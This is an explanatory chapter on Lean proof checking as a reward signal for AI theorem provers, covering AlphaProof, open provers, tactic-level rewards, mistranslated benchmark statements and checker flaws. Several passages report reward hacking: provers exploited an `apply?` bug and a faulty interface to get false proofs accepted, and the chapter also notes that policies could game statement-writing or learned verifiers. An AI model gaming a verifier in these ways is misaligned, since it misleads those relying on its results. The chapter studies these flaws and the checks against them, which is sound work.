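A formal proof checker examines every step of a proof, whereas checking a final answer against a known one leaves the reasoning unexamined. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules, so fluent wording cannot make an invalid step pass. But someone first has to write the problem in Lean, which cannot check whether that formal statement matches the original problem.

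### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement, such as this one:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P`

P and Q are any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is the name of the assumption that P and Q both hold. The part after the last colon is the goal.

The proof state consists of the available assumptions and the goals still to prove. Each step is a tactic, a command that changes the proof state. The table shows a three-step proof.

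| Tactic | Effect | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into its two halves | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

If the first tactic were `exact h`, Lean would report an error, because h proves P ∧ Q and the goal is Q ∧ P.

Tactics are programs and may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Tactics build a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from axioms to conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A small program called the kernel then checks that this term proves the statement.

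### Valid steps that make no progress

As discussed earlier, a verifier that accepts a share α of wrong solutions limits the accuracy of best-of-N, however many samples the policy draws. With a sound checker, α is 0 and this limit disappears. If the policy has any chance of writing a correct proof, drawing more samples raises the chance of finding one. Search can also drop an invalid step without losing a valid path.

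Lean does not measure progress, however. In the example, the tactic `rw [and_comm]` swaps the two halves of the goal, and using it again swaps them back. Lean accepts both steps, although they leave the proof where it started.

Valid tactics that don't help complete the proof are common. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover with 1 billion parameters. In a typical run, the program discarded 18% of the prover's otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal that the proof had already passed through. A second program, which deletes unnecessary tactics, shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It reduced a proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to three, whereas a reward for each valid tactic would have rewarded all 30.

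Search therefore still needs an estimate of progress, which usually comes from a learned model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) scores each proposed subgoal by adding the share of proof attempts that Lean accepts to a language model's rating of the subgoal from 0 to 1. A subgoal with no accepted proofs and a rating of 0.9 would outrank one with half its attempts accepted and a rating of 0.3. An inflated rating can thus waste computation or cause the search to miss a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid one.

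### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, combines Lean with a learned estimate of progress. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the proof state, proposes tactics and predicts how many more tactics the proof needs.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a tactic splits a goal, the return counts only the longest branch. If the two resulting goals need three and five more tactics, the return before the split is −6 instead of −9. Counting only the longest branch encourages the policy to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

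With a learned verifier, a fixed penalty per step could lead the policy to stop early. In AlphaProof, however, an attempt succeeds only with a complete proof, and the network trains only on successful attempts. The penalty may still encourage the policy to merge steps, since Lean allows several rewrites in one `rw` tactic. Merging does not affect the proof's validity. Kripner and Straka limit merging in their system by capping tactics at 24 tokens.

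The tree search converts a prediction of n remaining tactics into the value

Q = γ^(n − 1)

With γ = 0.98, as in NanoProof, Q is 1 for a goal that needs one more tactic and 0.45 for a goal that needs 40. The search uses Q as ordinary Monte Carlo tree search does, except that after a split it concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs every part.

Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written. A Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of one problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days and the reinforcement learning about 80,000, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day.

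For hard problems, AlphaProof can also train at test time. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them. The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks: miniF2F, mostly high-school competition problems; a collection of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry; and PutnamBench, drawn from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The PutnamBench figures include only problems from even-numbered years from 1990 onwards.

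| Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO problems | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computation rises 360,000-fold without the decline that over-optimization causes in searches guided by learned verifiers.

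At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them, with two to three days of test-time training for each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which is at the silver-medal level.

### Open provers in 2026

Later provers achieve more with much less computation per problem. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes an open model, released that July, with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active at a time. Mistral AI trained it by reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises it until it passes or the budget runs out. In the other, the model edits files and runs commands as a programmer would, and a separate program, SafeVerify, checks the finished proofs.

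Leanstral solved every miniF2F problem and 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, at a cost of about $4 per problem. It made up to eight attempts per problem, and it solved more PutnamBench problems as the token limit per attempt increased: 44 at 50,000 tokens, 244 at 200,000, 493 at 1 million, and 587 at 4 million. AlphaProof's accuracy also rose with a larger budget.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which also trained its model by reinforcement learning with Lean, reported in December 2025 that its model solved 88% of PutnamBench. Mistral AI estimates that this cost at least $300 per problem. By September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems.

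### Rewarding individual tactics

Many provers learn only from whether the whole proof passes. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, gives a reward after Lean compiles the full proof. Lean also reports which tactic failed, so a program can reward individual steps without a learned verifier.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, compared the two approaches. Their tactic rewards are

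- 1 for every tactic in a complete proof
- −0.05 for a tactic before the first error in a failed proof
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and every later one.

The algorithm subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which is normally part of the tactic's name.

| Tactic | Whole-proof advantage | Tactic advantage | Total at the first token |
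|---|---|---|---|
| In the complete proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the error onward | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Valid tactics in failed proofs still have a negative advantage, so training does not reinforce padding a failed proof with pointless valid steps. But the location of the error changes the advantage by only 0.05.

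Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples. The next table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
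| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Adding tactic rewards to the whole-proof reward improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 miniF2F test problems, and in one case not at all. Much of the largest gain did not come from locating errors. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, which removes information about where the proof failed, STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of miniF2F. On ProofNet, the uniform penalty lowered its score from 19.0% to 18.1%. The experiment suggests a small benefit for fairly weak provers but does not show whether stronger ones would benefit.

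*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) explored other partial rewards, based on the number of tactics and on how much work each tactic does automatically. Such rewards can still depend on where the policy divides its proof, even though Lean checks every step.

When unfinished work earns partial credit, average reward can also rise without more proofs passing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit to output that built but failed verification. By the end of training, the average reward was 0.752 on training problems, while on held-out problems it had fallen from a peak of 0.581 to 0.539. This looks like overfitting. Because of the partial credit, these averages don't show how many outputs Lean or a similar tool would fully accept.

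### Formal statements that do not match the problem

A correct formal version of the egg problem is (5 × 12 − 18) / 6 = 7. If a translator writes 12 instead of 18, the new statement (5 × 12 − 12) / 6 = 8 is also true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though the baker fills only 7 packs.

Some translation mistakes are harder to notice because Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics, so a statement can look right but mean something else. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives 0.

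*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or assumptions that contradict each other. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The versions overlap, so the counts are not error rates.

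The audit and earlier reports include several kinds of mistranslation:

- A linear algebra exercise in ProofNet omits the requirement that a vector space have finite dimension.
- An early CombiBench problem had assumptions that could never all hold, so any conclusion followed from them.
- The formal version of Problem 124, one of the research problems posed by Paul Erdős, was weaker than intended. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it, which exposed the mistake.

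Faulty statements can also lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two.

Hubert and colleagues had experts judge one translation by AlphaProof's translator for each of 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems. The experts found 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. Among the IMO problems, the rate was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics. These figures date from 2024, so current models may do better.

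A wrong translation of a problem into Lean does little harm in AlphaProof's training, because the resulting statement is still a valid problem to prove or disprove. The error matters when someone wants a solution to the original problem. It would also matter if one policy wrote both the statement and the proof and was rewarded whenever Lean accepted the proof, since the policy could then earn more reward by writing easier statements.

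Translators therefore need a different reward. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) gives its translator a reward of 1 if a program can show that the new statement is equivalent to a reference translation, and 0 otherwise. Hubert and colleagues similarly had AlphaProof try to prove that new translations matched expert ones, and kept the proven matches for training. Both methods need correct reference translations.

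Without a reference, a language model can compare the formal statement with the original, but its judgment is unreliable. On 92 problems with labelled errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such models to choose which statements people should review.

### Axioms and faulty checking code

A prover can also appear to succeed without a valid proof. Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`. According to Lean's documentation, this axiom can prove anything. Lean normally warns when a proof depends on it, and evaluation programs often search the proof text for `sorry`.

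In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug in the `apply?` tactic could suppress the warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, produced proofs that used the bug. Vamshi and Yang found these proofs by listing the axioms used in every PutnamBench proof that had compiled and passed the text search.

| Attempts per problem | False proofs from independent sampling | False proofs from tree search |
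|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts produced more false proofs with both methods, as expected when a verifier has a flaw that the policy can reach. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that tree search caused the higher numbers in the last column.

Kripner and Straka encountered a different flaw, in the separate program that connected their prover to Lean. The program ran one tactic at a time, and an old version did not always have Lean's kernel check the result. The prover found 12 false proofs of miniF2F problems that the program accepted but Lean rejected when it checked the complete files. The program's maintainers fixed the flaw in April 2025, and Kripner and Straka wrote a faster check that has the kernel examine only what each tactic adds.

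Lean's `native_decide` tactic is another risk because it runs compiled code and accepts the result. A proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks for proofs that may be misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed:

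1. List the axioms that the proof uses and allow only Lean's three standard ones.
2. Run lean4checker, which sends the stored proof through the kernel again.
3. Use comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it with the kernel outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the original statement.

AlphaProof's final test was similar to the first of these. Lean rechecked each proof as a complete file, and a further command confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. After all these checks, users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparator program and its isolated environment, and the formal statement.

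In the `apply?` and NanoProof cases, the fault was in the software around the kernel. Programmers can correct such a fault with a single fix that covers every proof. A learned verifier's errors are spread across an unknown range of texts, so retraining it on one exploit may leave many others.

### Checking ordinary-language reasoning with formal tools

Language models mostly reason in ordinary language, so *Safe* (2025) translates each step of a written solution into a Lean statement, has an automatic prover try to prove it, and assigns the step one of four states. The paper also introduces FormalStep, a dataset of 30,809 of these formal statements.

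A failed proof does not show that a step is wrong, because the translation may be faulty or the prover too weak. Even a high success rate per step leaves many solutions only partly checked. If the method can translate and prove 90% of correct steps, independently of each other, it confirms every step of a correct ten-step solution only about 35% of the time.

Checking steps separately can also miss how they fit together. In the wrong egg solution, Lean would reject 60 − 18 = 48 but accept 48 ÷ 6 = 8, even though 48 is the wrong number to divide. An accepted step can also be irrelevant to the question.

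Formal tools can instead supply training labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduces FoVer, which has language models solve formal logic and theorem-proving tasks, then uses Z3 and Isabelle to label the errors in each step. This avoids the noise of rollout labels and the cost of human labels. Some of what verifiers learned from the resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, transferred to reasoning in ordinary language.

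FoVer's training labels are exact, but the verifier trained on them still has to predict whether a new step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step-level verifier can be gamed in ways that a programmed check avoids. FoVer may reduce a verifier's errors, but a policy could still find those that remain.

### Where formal checking reaches

Formal checking now extends well beyond competition problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a pipeline that formalized solutions to about ten Erdős problems with little human help. ChatGPT explained the proofs, and Aristotle translated them into Lean. Leanstral solved 34% of a set of PhD-level algebra problems. It also completed 28.9% of the tasks in a benchmark drawn from a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, or 43.2% with eight attempts. Leanstral is only one inexpensive model, so its results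 are not an upper limit on what AI systems can prove.

Software can also have formal properties to prove. Leanstral proved that an implementation of AVL trees, which store sorted data, adds or deletes an item in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. The attempt used more than 2.7 million tokens. Mistral AI also built a pipeline that translates programs written in the language Rust into Lean, infers what the code should do, and tries to prove that it does. The pipeline reported 47 violated properties across 57 code repositories. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported.

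The other 36 reports show why the statement is still the weak point. Lean can prove that code violates a property, but not that the programmer intended the code to have that property.

Many tasks, such as writing a persuasive essay or giving advice that suits a particular person, have no complete formal statement. Even in mathematics, a missing library can prevent formal checking, which is why a different system from AlphaProof handled olympiad geometry. A learned grader such as DeepSeekMath-V2 can check proofs in ordinary language without translating them into a formal one, but it can make mistakes.

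Some tasks allow partial checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives checks from the declared input and output types of each component in a program. For example, such a check can confirm that a search tool returned a list of dates, but not that they are the dates the user needed.
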